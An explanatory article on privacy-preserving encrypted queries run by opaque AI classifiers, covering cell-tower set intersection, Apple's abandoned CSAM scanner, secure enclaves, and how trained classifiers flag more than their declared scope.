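# Narrow encrypted queries computed by opaque AI classifiers: what limits them and what does not

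## Encrypted queries, classifiers and the two meanings of "narrow"

An encrypted query is a computation on private data that gives an authority the answer to one question and keeps everything else hidden. Police might ask telephone companies which phones were near three crime scenes, or a messaging service might ask whether a photograph on a user's phone is illegal. Cryptography can provide the answer without showing anybody the phone records or the photo album. Whether innocent people are left alone depends on the question as well as the encryption. People can write down some questions for others to read, but other questions are answered by a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into a score or a yes/no flag. Nobody writes down what a classifier will flag, and even its developers may be unable to say.

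Ben Garfinkel, who later wrote on the subject at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, made the optimistic case in a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco. He proposed that software could stand between officials and data as a sniffer dog stands between a police officer and a bag. Without the dog, an officer who wonders whether the bag holds a bomb must either open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With the dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never errs, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also tell that a dog did the checking and hear whether it barked, which makes a false report hard to get away with. *Structured Transparency*, a lesson from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, uses the same example. American judges have argued over such detectors since at least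 1984, when, as *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) recounts, Justice William Brennan imagined one for cocaine.

### The cell-tower search

In Garfinkel's example for data, police believe that the same person robbed three banks but do not know who. They want to know whether any phone was near all three banks when they were robbed.

The FBI ran this search in the High Country Bandits case. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that agents collected cell-tower records covering about 150,000 phone users, compared the sets, and found that only one phone appeared in all of them. Its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI also collected the numbers of some 149,999 bystanders, and because there was no accountability procedure, outsiders could not tell whether it kept those numbers, shared them or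 investigated any of them further.

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) had already described a way to get the one number without the others. A repository holds the records encrypted, with one layer of encryption for each of several government agencies. Each agency in turn replaces its layer with one from a different cipher. The original cipher is randomised, so encrypting the same phone number twice gives two strings that look unrelated, but the replacement always turns the same number into the same string. Once every agency has done this, they can all see which strings occur in all three sets, though none knows what number any string stands for. They then jointly decrypt only the matching strings. If the overlap is much larger than expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its key. The 2016 version by Segal and colleagues took 10.5 minutes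 on 150,000 records, compared with almost two hours for the first implementation.

The cell-tower search picks people out by a one-sentence rule: flag a phone number if it occurs in the records of all three towers during the stated hours. A query's criterion is the set of inputs it actually flags, whatever its label. Anyone, including a judge or a defence lawyer, can work out this search's criterion by reading the rule, without running the search. They can see, for example, that it would flag the phone of a delivery driver whose round happened to pass each bank at the relevant time.

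The search is not lawful just because it is readable. In August 2026 a US federal judge in Mississippi, Carlton Reeves, held that no warrant for a "tower dump", the wholesale handover of a tower's records, can satisfy the Fourth Amendment. One of the applications failed even though it asked only for devices that had connected to two or more of the towers. Mondaq's *Signal Lost* traces the reasoning to an earlier appeals court ruling that the search itself, and not just its results, must be narrowly tailored. Prosecutors moved on November 30 to withdraw their appeal, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's DOJ Backs Down Over Cellphone Surveillance of Thousands of Americans* (2026). The warrants would have required carriers to hand over readable records, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat an encrypted intersection.

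### The tools

Secure computation methods compute a function on private inputs and reveal only its output. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that two parties could do this without a trusted go-between, and later cryptographers extended the result to any function and any number of parties, as Garfinkel (2021) explains in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*. One common technique splits each secret into shares. In OpenMined's example, the owner of the number 5 splits it into -1 for Alex and 6 for Bob. Neither share alone reveals the number. If Alex and Bob each double their share, the shares add up to 10, so they have doubled a number that neither of them knows. Private set intersection is the special case in which the output is whatever two or more secret lists have in common, as in the bank search. Another example is a system designed to find value-added tax fraud in Estonia by matching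 declared sales against declared purchases, without exposing any company's books. Estonia never adopted the system, though Garfinkel believed in 2018 that it had and corrected this in the later report.

Homomorphic encryption, also a form of secure computation, lets a computer work on data while the data stay encrypted. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. A hospital could send encrypted genetic data to a company, which would compute a list of health risks and send it back without seeing either. Working on encrypted data is slower. *COED Technologies*, a set of lecture slides by de Saint Guilhem from 2025, describes fully homomorphic encryption as computationally demanding, and computation on shares as less demanding but dependent on several parties. Those parties must not pool their shares.

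A secure enclave uses hardware to similar effect. It is a walled-off part of a processor whose memory is unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and to whoever administers it. The enclave takes in encrypted data, decrypts them, runs a program on them and releases only the answer. Before sending anything, a user can request an attestation, which is a statement containing a fingerprint of the loaded program, signed with a key rooted in the chip. Enclaves run at close to ordinary speed, which matters for large classifiers. But users have to trust the manufacturer and hope that the chip has no exploitable flaw, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves more than once.

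A commitment lets the operator of a secret model fix which model it is without revealing it. The operator combines the model file with a random value, runs both through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can recover the model from the string, and the operator cannot later produce a different model that gives the same string. An inspector who later receives the model and the random value can therefore check that it is the model the operator committed to.

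Zero-knowledge proofs convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. In Garfinkel's illustration, Alice wants to show Bob that two cups hold equal numbers of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret quantity of balls in a bucket and announces what the total will be after she pours in either cup. Bob chooses the cup, Alice pours, and Bob counts. If the cups differ, her announcement can be right for only one of them, so she has at most an even chance of going undetected. Over ten rounds, each with a new secret quantity in the bucket, that chance falls below one in a thousand. Bob still does not know what the cups hold, because he never learns how many balls were in the bucket at the start. The same principle works for computations. Garfinkel's talk cites a scheme by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in which an agency proves to the public that it is applying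 the procedure an auditor approved, without revealing the procedure.

Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot check its contents. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. In *SoK*, a survey of content moderation under encryption, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) distinguish a spam filter that informs only the user, which keeps the message confidential, from systems that alert the company or the police, which do not. In 2021 an academic group and Apple independently proposed protocols that would report images matching a list of known material. The academics had reservations about such systems, and Apple eventually did too.

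Both of those protocols relied on perceptual hashes. An ordinary hash of an image changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match by cropping or resizing the picture. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little if the image still looks much the same. An image meets the criterion, and the software reports a match, if its fingerprint is close enough to an entry on a list of hashes. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American child-protection body, began compiling hashes of abuse images in the early 2000s and in 2008 adopted PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that companies still use widely. Operators keep such lists secret to make evasion harder but, as Scheffler and Mayer point out, users then cannot readily verify that the system detects only what its operator claims.

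A classifier needs no list of known images, so it can flag pictures that nobody has catalogued. Developers collect examples, people label them ("illegal", "legal"), and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree well with the labels. The finished model then scores new inputs, and the operator picks a threshold above which they are flagged. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 flags less innocent material but also catches less of the target. The weights and the threshold together determine what is flagged, and the criterion is not written in words anywhere. Garfinkel argued in 2018 that software is easier to inspect than a police officer's brain, since one can often look at the source code. That is true of the cell-tower search, but the source code of a trained classifier is mostly generic arithmetic, and an inspector can learn very little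 from reading it about which photographs will be flagged.

### Trask's encrypted classifier

In June 2017, the machine learning researcher Andrew Trask proposed a form of surveillance that would invade the privacy only of criminals and terrorists. His essay, *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017), described running a neural network, a kind of classifier loosely modelled on the brain, under homomorphic encryption. The network would make predictions about private data without exposing either the data or the model. Trask built a prototype and tested it on a spam-detection dataset, with unwanted email standing in for crime.

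One reason to hide the model is that a smuggler with a readable copy could reword a message until its score dropped below the threshold. But hiding it removes the main safeguard of the bank search, which was that outsiders could read the rule. The promise that only criminals lose their privacy then holds only if the network flags only criminals, and encryption doesn't affect whom it flags.

In 2021, Garfinkel developed the idea into a full procedure that uses secure multiparty computation instead of homomorphic encryption. Companies keep their users' data. A government agency builds a classifier for some crime and tests whether its false positive rate is within a legal limit, and an independent body confirms the results. The agency and the companies then run the classifier jointly, and the agency receives a list of the people whose scores are high enough. It may need a judge's approval to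 get more data on them. Garfinkel considered this infeasible at the time, partly because it required too much computation and partly because classifiers were not accurate enough for most crimes. He also warned that it would help enforce unjust laws as well as just ones.

The ceiling on false positives, which seems to serve as the procedure's check on the classifier, limits how many innocent people are flagged but not who they are. If the law allows one wrong flag per thousand innocent people, it permits about 150 wrong flags in a population the size of the one in the bank case. Those 150 people could have nothing in common, or they could all be members of the same mosque.

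### Narrow output, narrow criterion

An encrypted query can be called narrow in two senses. It has a narrow output if its answer reveals few bits, for instance one yes or no. It has a narrow criterion if it flags only inputs within its declared scope, which is the purpose stated by the operator or in law. Scheffler and Mayer draw the underlying distinction for content moderation, using separate symbols for the class of content a system flags and the class it is attempting to capture. A criterion is narrow when the first class falls entirely within the second, so a classifier that misses half of all illegal images can still have a narrow criterion.

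The dog's bark is one bit, whatever sets it off. If the trainers always hid their explosives in new rucksacks, the dog might learn to bark at the smell of new nylon as well as at bombs. Its output would be just as narrow, but its criterion would now cover many of the hikers at the airport. Garfinkel's version of the example assumed a dog with perfect accuracy, and therefore a narrow criterion. In practice, the dog's handler would soon notice the problem, because searches would keep turning up bags with no bomb in them.

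The cell-tower search can go wrong in the same way. An official could declare a robbery investigation and enter the towers nearest to three union meetings. The search would return a handful of phone numbers, no more than a real robbery search might, and all of them would be outside the declared scope. This abuse is at least visible in the query, because the agencies in the protocol of Segal and colleagues have to agree beforehand on which sets they will compare, and any of them can look up what was near the towers.

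Suppose a model labeled "detects illegal images" runs on a few hundred million phones and sends back one bit per photograph. It reports illegal images, a fair number of parents' bath-time pictures, and any photograph that shows a certain protest flag. When a photograph shows the flag, the authority can infer from the bit that this person was probably at the protest, even though the output is still only one bit. Someone who sees only the bits cannot tell the three kinds of photograph apart, and the users do not see even the bits. An auditor with full access could catch the problem at once by testing the model on pictures of the flag, but only if the auditor had already thought of that flag.

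## What the cryptography guarantees and what it leaves open

Cryptographers define the security of an encrypted query by comparing it with an imaginary version in which everyone hands their data to a perfectly honest clerk, who works out the answer, gives it to whoever is entitled to it, and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if a cheat can achieve nothing in it that they could not also achieve with the clerk. If x is the private data and f is the function the parties have agreed to compute, a secure protocol gives the authority the correct value of f(x) and reveals nothing about x beyond what the authority could work out from that value and what it already knew.

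The definition places no restriction on the function f. If two colleagues use a secure protocol to compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the result and their own. Even f(x) = x is allowed. A protocol that gives the police a suspect's whole photo album is secure for that function, because the honest clerk would have handed over the album too. The cryptographer Ran Canetti devised the framework behind one of the strictest versions of the definition. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, which he wrote with Ha and Kaptchuk, points out that a proof that a protocol meets the definition does not prevent people from using it to compute something that reveals too much, or ensure that they enter the right data.

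### The part of the function that nobody reads

A classifier combines mostly generic code with a second part, w, that determines what the code looks for. This may be the weights of a neural network, a hash list or a written policy. The query is then f(x; w), where f is the code and x is the input. In hash matching, f compares a picture's fingerprint with every entry in w. The same code can flag abuse images with one list and a banned cartoon or a photograph of a leaked memo with another. If an inspector approves the code but the operator keeps w secret or can replace it, the inspector has in effect approved every query the code can run.

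Security requirements often include keeping w secret. A protocol can treat w as the operator's private input, just as x is the user's, and must then protect both. A protocol that revealed enough about the hash list for users to check it would not meet this requirement.

The extreme case is a general language model that reads its policy as text. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label messages according to a developer's policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the developer supplies the policy when the model runs, so changing it requires no retraining. Someone could switch the model from flagging fake product reviews to flagging criticism of the king by editing a paragraph. Anyone can download the weights, but inspecting them would not reveal what a particular deployment was flagging.

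If the operator publishes a written policy, outsiders can read what the classifier is supposed to look for, which they can't do with a hash list. The content it flags still depends on how the model applies the policy. Reviewers can also check the models' written reasoning, although OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes hallucinated reasoning among the problems it covers.

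### What one bit limits

For a yes/no answer, information theory puts a ceiling on how much the authority can learn. Treat the private data as a random quantity X. The mutual information I(X; f(X)) is the number of bits by which the answer reduces the authority's uncertainty about X, on average. It equals H(f(X)), the unpredictability of the answer, minus whatever unpredictability would remain for someone who already knew X. That remainder cannot be negative, and an answer with two possible values has at most one bit of unpredictability. So

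I(X; f(X)) ≤ H(f(X)) ≤ 1 bit.

The bound holds for every w, however the operator chose it. In practice the average is often far lower. If a classifier flags one photograph in a thousand, H is about 0.011 bits, so the answer reveals almost nothing about a typical photograph. A "yes" reveals much more about the person flagged, because it places their photograph in the top thousandth, which is about ten bits of information.

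The bound also doesn't depend on which fact the authority learns. A classifier that flags illegal images has the same H as one that flags a protest banner if both flag the same share of photographs. Prior knowledge can make a single bit decisive. For example, an authority that has traced a leak to one of two officials needs only one more bit to identify the source. The bound applies to a single query, so an authority that runs many queries can collect many bits.

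OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, has this kind of narrow output. It is meant to detect misuse of OpenAI's most advanced models by business customers without keeping their data. Its rival Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they want to use two of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In OpenAI's system, an automated review examines the customer's traffic, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 32 values and would carry at most five bits. Unlike users under Apple's plan for their photographs, the customer receives the full alert, so a bank whose routine fraud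 reports kept setting off the classifier would find out and could complain.

### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs for known child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, as iPhones uploaded them to its iCloud storage service. It published the matching protocol in detail, with proofs of its security, but the list of fingerprints the photographs would be checked against was secret.

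The check began on the phone, where a program called NeuralHash computed a perceptual hash of each picture. The list of hashes to compare against came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Apple later said it would use only images held by at least two child-protection organisations. Apple "blinded" the listed hashes by scrambling each one with a secret key, and planned to send the resulting table to every device in an operating-system update. A phone could use the table but not unscramble it.

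Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the matching step, a form of private set intersection. It relies on points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can easily multiply by a secret number, though nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Apple chooses a secret number α and publishes L = αG, where G is a standard point. For each listed hash h, it converts h to a point H(h) and stores αH(h) in the table. When the phone has a new picture with hash y, it looks up the entry P at the position assigned to y, picks random numbers β and γ, and computes

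Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.

The phone encrypts some data about the picture with a key derived from S, and sends Apple the encrypted data and Q. If y is on the list, P is αH(y), so S equals αQ. Apple knows α, so it can compute the key. If y is not on the list, S is a random point unrelated to Q, and Apple cannot decrypt the data. The phone cannot tell whether y is on the list.

Each match released one share of a second key, which Apple could assemble only once the number of matching pictures in an account exceeded a threshold. Until then, a match did not let Apple see anything about the picture. Phones would also send some synthetic matches, so Apple could not be sure how many real matches an account below the threshold had. Above the threshold, Apple could open the data attached to all the matching pictures, so the output was no longer a single bit. Apple's staff would then look at the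 pictures before reporting anyone. Apple put the chance of a false positive at one in a trillion, according to Asecuritysite's *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021).

The protocol's guarantee depends on the list of hashes the server enters. Bhowmick and colleagues require that even a dishonest server learn nothing about a user's pictures beyond the protocol's output for that list. Pinkas made a stronger claim in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, an expert review published by Apple, writing that the system could reveal no information about non-CSAM content. That is true only if every entry on the list comes from an illegal image and no innocent picture shares a hash with one. Canetti and colleagues suggest the more accurate wording that Apple learns nothing about images whose hashes differ from those Apple selected. Bellare, another of Apple's reviewers, cautioned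 in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that a proof rules out attacks in an abstract model and does not cover everything that can go wrong in a real system.

Users could have checked some parts of the design and not others.

| Part of the system | Could users check it? |
|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Yes, with expert help, because it ran on the phone |
| Matching protocol | Yes on paper, since Apple published the mathematics |
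| Match threshold | Yes, because the phone needed to know it |
| Whether every phone had the same list | Only by comparing copies |
| Which pictures the list came from | No |
| Whether their own pictures had matched | No |
| How Apple's staff judged the matches | No |

Experts disagreed about whether users could be sure they all had the same list. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) says that users could verify this because Apple would publish the blinded table. Canetti and colleagues say that the system had no mechanism to ensure that the lists were the same. Two users could compare their tables, but the protocol would not have stopped Apple from sending a third user a different one. Apple said that security researchers would be able to inspect the encrypted database, as iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review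 for its new CSAM detection feature* reported, but it never specified how the auditing would work. The protocol did allow a trusted third party with access to the real list to certify that Apple had blinded it correctly. This certificate would not show that the pictures behind the hashes were illegal, a gap that later proposals for verifying hash lists try to narrow.

The protocol's requirements prevented users from checking which pictures the list came from or whether their own pictures had matched. Bhowmick and colleagues wanted the phone to learn nothing about the list except its size, and nothing about how many pictures had matched, because an abuser could otherwise upload test pictures to work out what was on the list. The same rule also prevents an innocent user from finding out whether the list contains, for example, a protest poster.

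Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that had apparently gone unnoticed during years of public argument over the plan. To save space, Apple stored photographs using convergent encryption, which derives the key from the picture itself, so two people with identical files produce identical encrypted files. If one user exceeded the threshold and Apple decrypted a matching picture, Apple could find everyone else who had stored the identical file, including people below the threshold, whose pictures Apple had promised it could not see. The proof of the matching protocol remained correct, but it did not cover the storage system.

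Apple never deployed the scanner. It had postponed the launch by early September 2021 and had scrapped the plan by 2023, according to updates in *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*.

### Proving that everyone faces the same rule

Apple's users could not rule out that Apple would treat some of them differently from others. Cryptography can help with that. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) defines "procedural regularity" as the condition that an authority makes its decisions under announced rules and applies them consistently in every case. Its worked example is the US diversity visa lottery, in which a rejected applicant might wonder whether chance or an official's whim decided the outcome.

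To prove procedural regularity, an agency publishes a commitment to its rule before it sees any cases. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gives this result, meaning that the answer equals f(x; w) and w is the same w the agency committed to. An official therefore cannot quietly use a harsher rule for a personal enemy.

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A classifier that secretly flags protest banners satisfies it as long as it flags everyone's. They also describe extensions that could enforce some substantive choices, such as making a credit decision blind to race. This is easiest when race is a separate entry on a form, because the agency can prove it left that entry out. A photo classifier takes the whole photograph as input, with no separate entry for "protest banner"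 that the agency could leave out.

The rule in this scheme does not have to be public. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a system for agencies whose rules are classified. The agency records commitments on a blockchain, so that it cannot backdate them, and publishes zero-knowledge proofs that its records comply with its rules. Anyone can verify the proofs, so the public would know that the agency was following its rules without seeing the rules or the records. The paper opens with Kafka's line about how painful it is "to be ruled by laws that one does not know". With a trained classifier, even the officials who run it may not know what it flags, unlike Kafka's nobles, who knew the laws.

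### Structured transparency and its critics

Andrew Trask proposed the encrypted crime classifier in 2017 and later worked with Bluemke, Garfinkel and others on a broader account of what such a system needs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) lists five components. Input privacy lets people process data that they cannot see. Output privacy prevents the recipient from inferring the data from the answer. Input verification shows that the data come from a trusted source, and output verification lets someone check properties of the computation. Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement.

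Procedural regularity covers part of output verification. Trask and colleagues also want an outside auditor to be able to run targeted tests on a secret credit-scoring algorithm, such as a test of fairness, without the algorithm being made public. Flow governance bears directly on w. A government that can replace a hash list alone controls the query, whatever the original approval was for. Secure computation can require several parties to agree before anything runs, much as a safe-deposit box can need more than one key.

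The framework does not settle which flows of information are acceptable. For that, Trask and colleagues turn to "contextual integrity", a theory associated with Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that people care less about how much information moves than about whether its movement follows the norms of the setting where they shared it. Suppose a mother photographs her son's rash for his doctor, and a classifier sends the police one bit about the picture. Even if the encryption worked perfectly, the police have learned something from a picture she shared for medical care. On this view, a narrow output does not make the query acceptable.

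Some critics argue that privacy tools can make surveillance easier to accept. A company that cannot read its users' photographs can tell a government that scanning them is impossible, but once it has built a scanner that keeps innocent photographs private, it can only refuse to scan for anything else. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) describes fears among security researchers and digital-rights campaigners that governments would turn Apple's system into a tool of mass surveillance. Apple said it would resist such demands, but critics pointed to concessions it had already made to governments. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic" and give the example of a company that trains a model on people's online activity without seeing the data, then uses the model to manipulate them.

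Garfinkel argues, against such critics, that software is easier to inspect than a police officer's brain. Kroll and colleagues add that people can specify in advance what a program should do and verify it afterwards, but they concede that source code shows little of a rule learned from data. Software is still easier to test, because an auditor can show a classifier a million photographs and get the same answers the next day, which nobody could do with a police officer. But the auditor needs access to the model, and operators who want to prevent evasion have a reason to refuse. If nobody independent can run the classifier, a police officer is arguably easier to examine, since a defence lawyer can at least question the officer in court.

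### What changes with an enclave

Companies that want to run large classifiers on private messages often use secure enclaves for their speed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes an enclave as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Users no longer have to trust the cloud provider with their data, but they do have to trust the chip maker and all the code inside the enclave.

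Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, contrast this with the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption helps provide. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need so much computing power that the work moves to a company server. They question whether enclaves on that server solve the problem, and conclude that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict.

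Recent failures support their caution. WhatsApp uses enclaves to run AI features, such as message summaries, on encrypted chats. Before the launch, auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy model, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has since patched them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that every "unmeasured input", meaning anything the enclave loads that its attestation does not cover, can become a vulnerability. If the weights or the policy are among these inputs, the attestation verifies f, but the operator can still change w.

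In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, which offers AI models inside enclaves. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the breach to a flaw in the program that serves the models. A control route intended for updating a model's weights could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect it. A company that reviews NEAR AI's software had reported the unset password in August but missed two other flaws that the attack needed. Phala, another enclave company, was also breached, and its server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection altogether.

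An operator can close the gap that Trail of Bits describes by including the weights in the attestation. Each user can then confirm that the server is running the same model as yesterday and the same model for everyone. But the check only compares two strings of characters and doesn't show what the model detects, so a model that flags protest banners could also pass.

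## How a trained classifier flags more than its label says

A dishonest operator could train a classifier to flag protest banners, but a classifier can also flag the wrong things when everyone involved is honest. Any feature that helps predict the labels in the training examples can become part of the criterion. If most of the illegal pictures in a training set happen to show unmade beds, an unmade bed may raise the score even though nobody decided that it should. Tests may not reveal the problem if the test pictures come from the same collection.

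### From declared scope to criterion

Grooming is an adult's effort to win a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. A messaging service might declare that its classifier "detects grooming", which sounds specific. In *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025), Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues trained such a detector without gathering users' messages in one place, and described the weaknesses of the data available for the task.

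The chats labeled as grooming come from Perverted Justice, a website whose adult volunteers pretended to be children in order to catch predators. The volunteers often tried to get the other person to be sexually explicit and arrange a meeting, and the chats lack some features of real grooming, such as sexual extortion. The chats labeled as normal come from IRC, an old network of chatrooms, and Omegle, a site that connected strangers, rather than from relatives, friends or couples. The label "grooming" therefore means "from the decoy website", and a model can score well by learning anything that distinguishes that website's chats from those on IRC and Omegle. Other datasets can be even less realistic. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, describes one that consists mainly of fiction.

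The detector uses BERT, a language model, to convert each stretch of conversation into 768 numbers. Training gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum determines the score. If enough of the last ten stretches score highly, the detector raises a warning. An inspector could read all 768 weights and still not know what the detector flags, because none of the numbers stands for anything as recognisable as "asks whether the parents are home".

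Chehbouni and colleagues expect mistakes on sexual or intimate conversations, and warn of bias against sex workers, LGBTQI+ people and people who date online. A couple's messages may contain sexual remarks and a plan to meet, as the decoy chats do, and the training set includes few couples from which the model could learn the difference. The chats of convicted offenders would be more realistic training data, but a model trained on them might learn to associate the speech of groups over-represented in prison with predatory behaviour.

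The detector gives every conversation a score, even if it looks little like the training examples. In tests, one version flagged 85% of grooming chats and 3% of normal ones. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 78% and 1%. But the normal chats in the tests came from the same sources as those used in training, so the 1% figure may not hold for messages between a married couple, or a father and his daughter.

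### Matching known images and predicting new ones

Hash matching avoids much of this trouble because its targets are particular pictures. If L is the list, P the perceptual hash and d the largest distance that counts as a match, a matching system flags the set

{x : distance(P(x), h) ≤ d for some h in L}.

An auditor who has the pictures behind the list can check that each one is illegal. Nobody can list in advance the innocent pictures that will match by accident, but their share is limited. If an innocent picture matches any given entry with probability at most p, it matches at least one of N entries with probability at most Np. Scheffler and Mayer give false positive rates for perceptual hashes of about one in 1,000 to three in 100 million. At the lowest rate, 4.5 billion innocent images, a 2017 estimate of WhatsApp's daily traffic, would produce about 135 false flags.

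A classifier for new illegal images is meant to detect a legal category, but it is trained on only a sample of the images in that category. Gutfeter et al. (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, trained theirs partly on images with coarse labels. Some images labeled as sexual posing may have shown sexual activity, and the data were skewed by age and sex. Most of the innocent examples contained nudity or mild erotica, which should help keep the model from treating nudity alone as illegal.

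Even with perfect labels, a classifier cannot learn facts that are missing from the picture. Chehbouni and colleagues mention a father who came under investigation for child sexual abuse after he sent a paediatrician naked pictures of his toddler. He had taken them for the doctor, so no existing hash list could have contained them.

A classifier of this kind flags every picture x whose score s(x; w) is above the threshold t, where w is the classifier's weights. There is no list of these pictures for an auditor to go through. The auditor can compute the score of any one picture but cannot try them all, since there are 2^10,000 possible images of just 100 by 100 black or white pixels.

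Grooming in text is even harder to define, because the same words can be innocent or criminal depending on who writes them. "Don't tell your mum" could come from an abuser or from an uncle planning a surprise party. Written rules can also be far too broad. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Europol list of some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and warns that scanning phones for them would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A hunter who read that list would know what had flagged him. A trained text classifier may well make fewer mistakes, but it contains no readable list of what it flags.

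### Proxies in deployed classifiers

Commercial hate-speech filters are a well-documented case of classifiers relying on a feature nobody approved. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five services that websites use to screen comments, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw. They could not see the models' weights, so they sent about five million queries in 2024 and studied the answers. One test set contained 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

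Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the words themselves were responsible by taking sentences that mentioned minorities and swapping in the corresponding majority group, leaving the rest unchanged. Terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The likely cause is training data in which such words appear mostly in examples of hate. In one public dataset that the audit used, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minorities were labeled "hate speech". A model makes fewer errors on training data like that if it treats "gay" as a sign of hate. A model that relies on such words also misses hate speech that avoids them. On a test set of veiled hate speech, Jigsaw's service missed three-quarters of the toxic statements.

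The audit's 400 statements came from a partly synthetic dataset, so the exact figures call for some caution. Google's service also flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, yet the swapping test showed no large bias against words for Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible but could not confirm or rule this out, even with millions of queries.

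Developers can reduce this kind of error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which screen what people type into AI chatbots, on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attacks. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such phrase and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But each group had only 113 prompts, so a model that flagged none could still have a true error rate as high as about 2.7%, using the 95% confidence bound of roughly 3/n for zero errors in n trials.

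*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) links false flags to synthetic training sets with too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One such prompt is "How to kill a Python process?", a programmer's question quoted in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* also warns that a model can learn to associate a language or script with harm if it appears mainly in the harmful examples.

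Surveillance software makes similar mistakes. Gaggle scans what American students write and store on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, and covers about 6 million students in 1,500 districts, according to Fortune (2025). In Lawrence, Kansas, it raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025, Associated Press) reports that school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged a college essay for containing the words "mental health". Officials also questioned photography students about suspected nudity. One of the students worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

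Lawrence officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The alert counts show how often it flagged harmless material, but unlike the word-swapping test, they can't show which features it relied on. The photography students learned of the mistake because their files disappeared and the school called them in.

### A billion images a day

When the target is rare, even a small error rate produces mostly false flags. Suppose a service carries one billion images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and its classifier catches 90% of the illegal images and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 900 images correctly and about one million wrongly. The classifier gives the right answer for 99.9% of images, yet only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

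If π is the share of images that are illegal, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent images it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

For at least half the flags to be correct, f can be no higher than about πc, which here is 0.9 in a million.

| Innocent images flagged | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
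|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 900 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 900 | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million | 30 | 900 | 97% |

Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey, which covered many kinds of content, found that machine-learning systems typically had error rates between one in 100 and one in ten. The bottom row uses their best rate for a perceptual hash, although hash matching would catch 900 images only if they were already on the list. Officials and critics in the European Union disagree about the error rates of real scanners, but the formula works for any rate.

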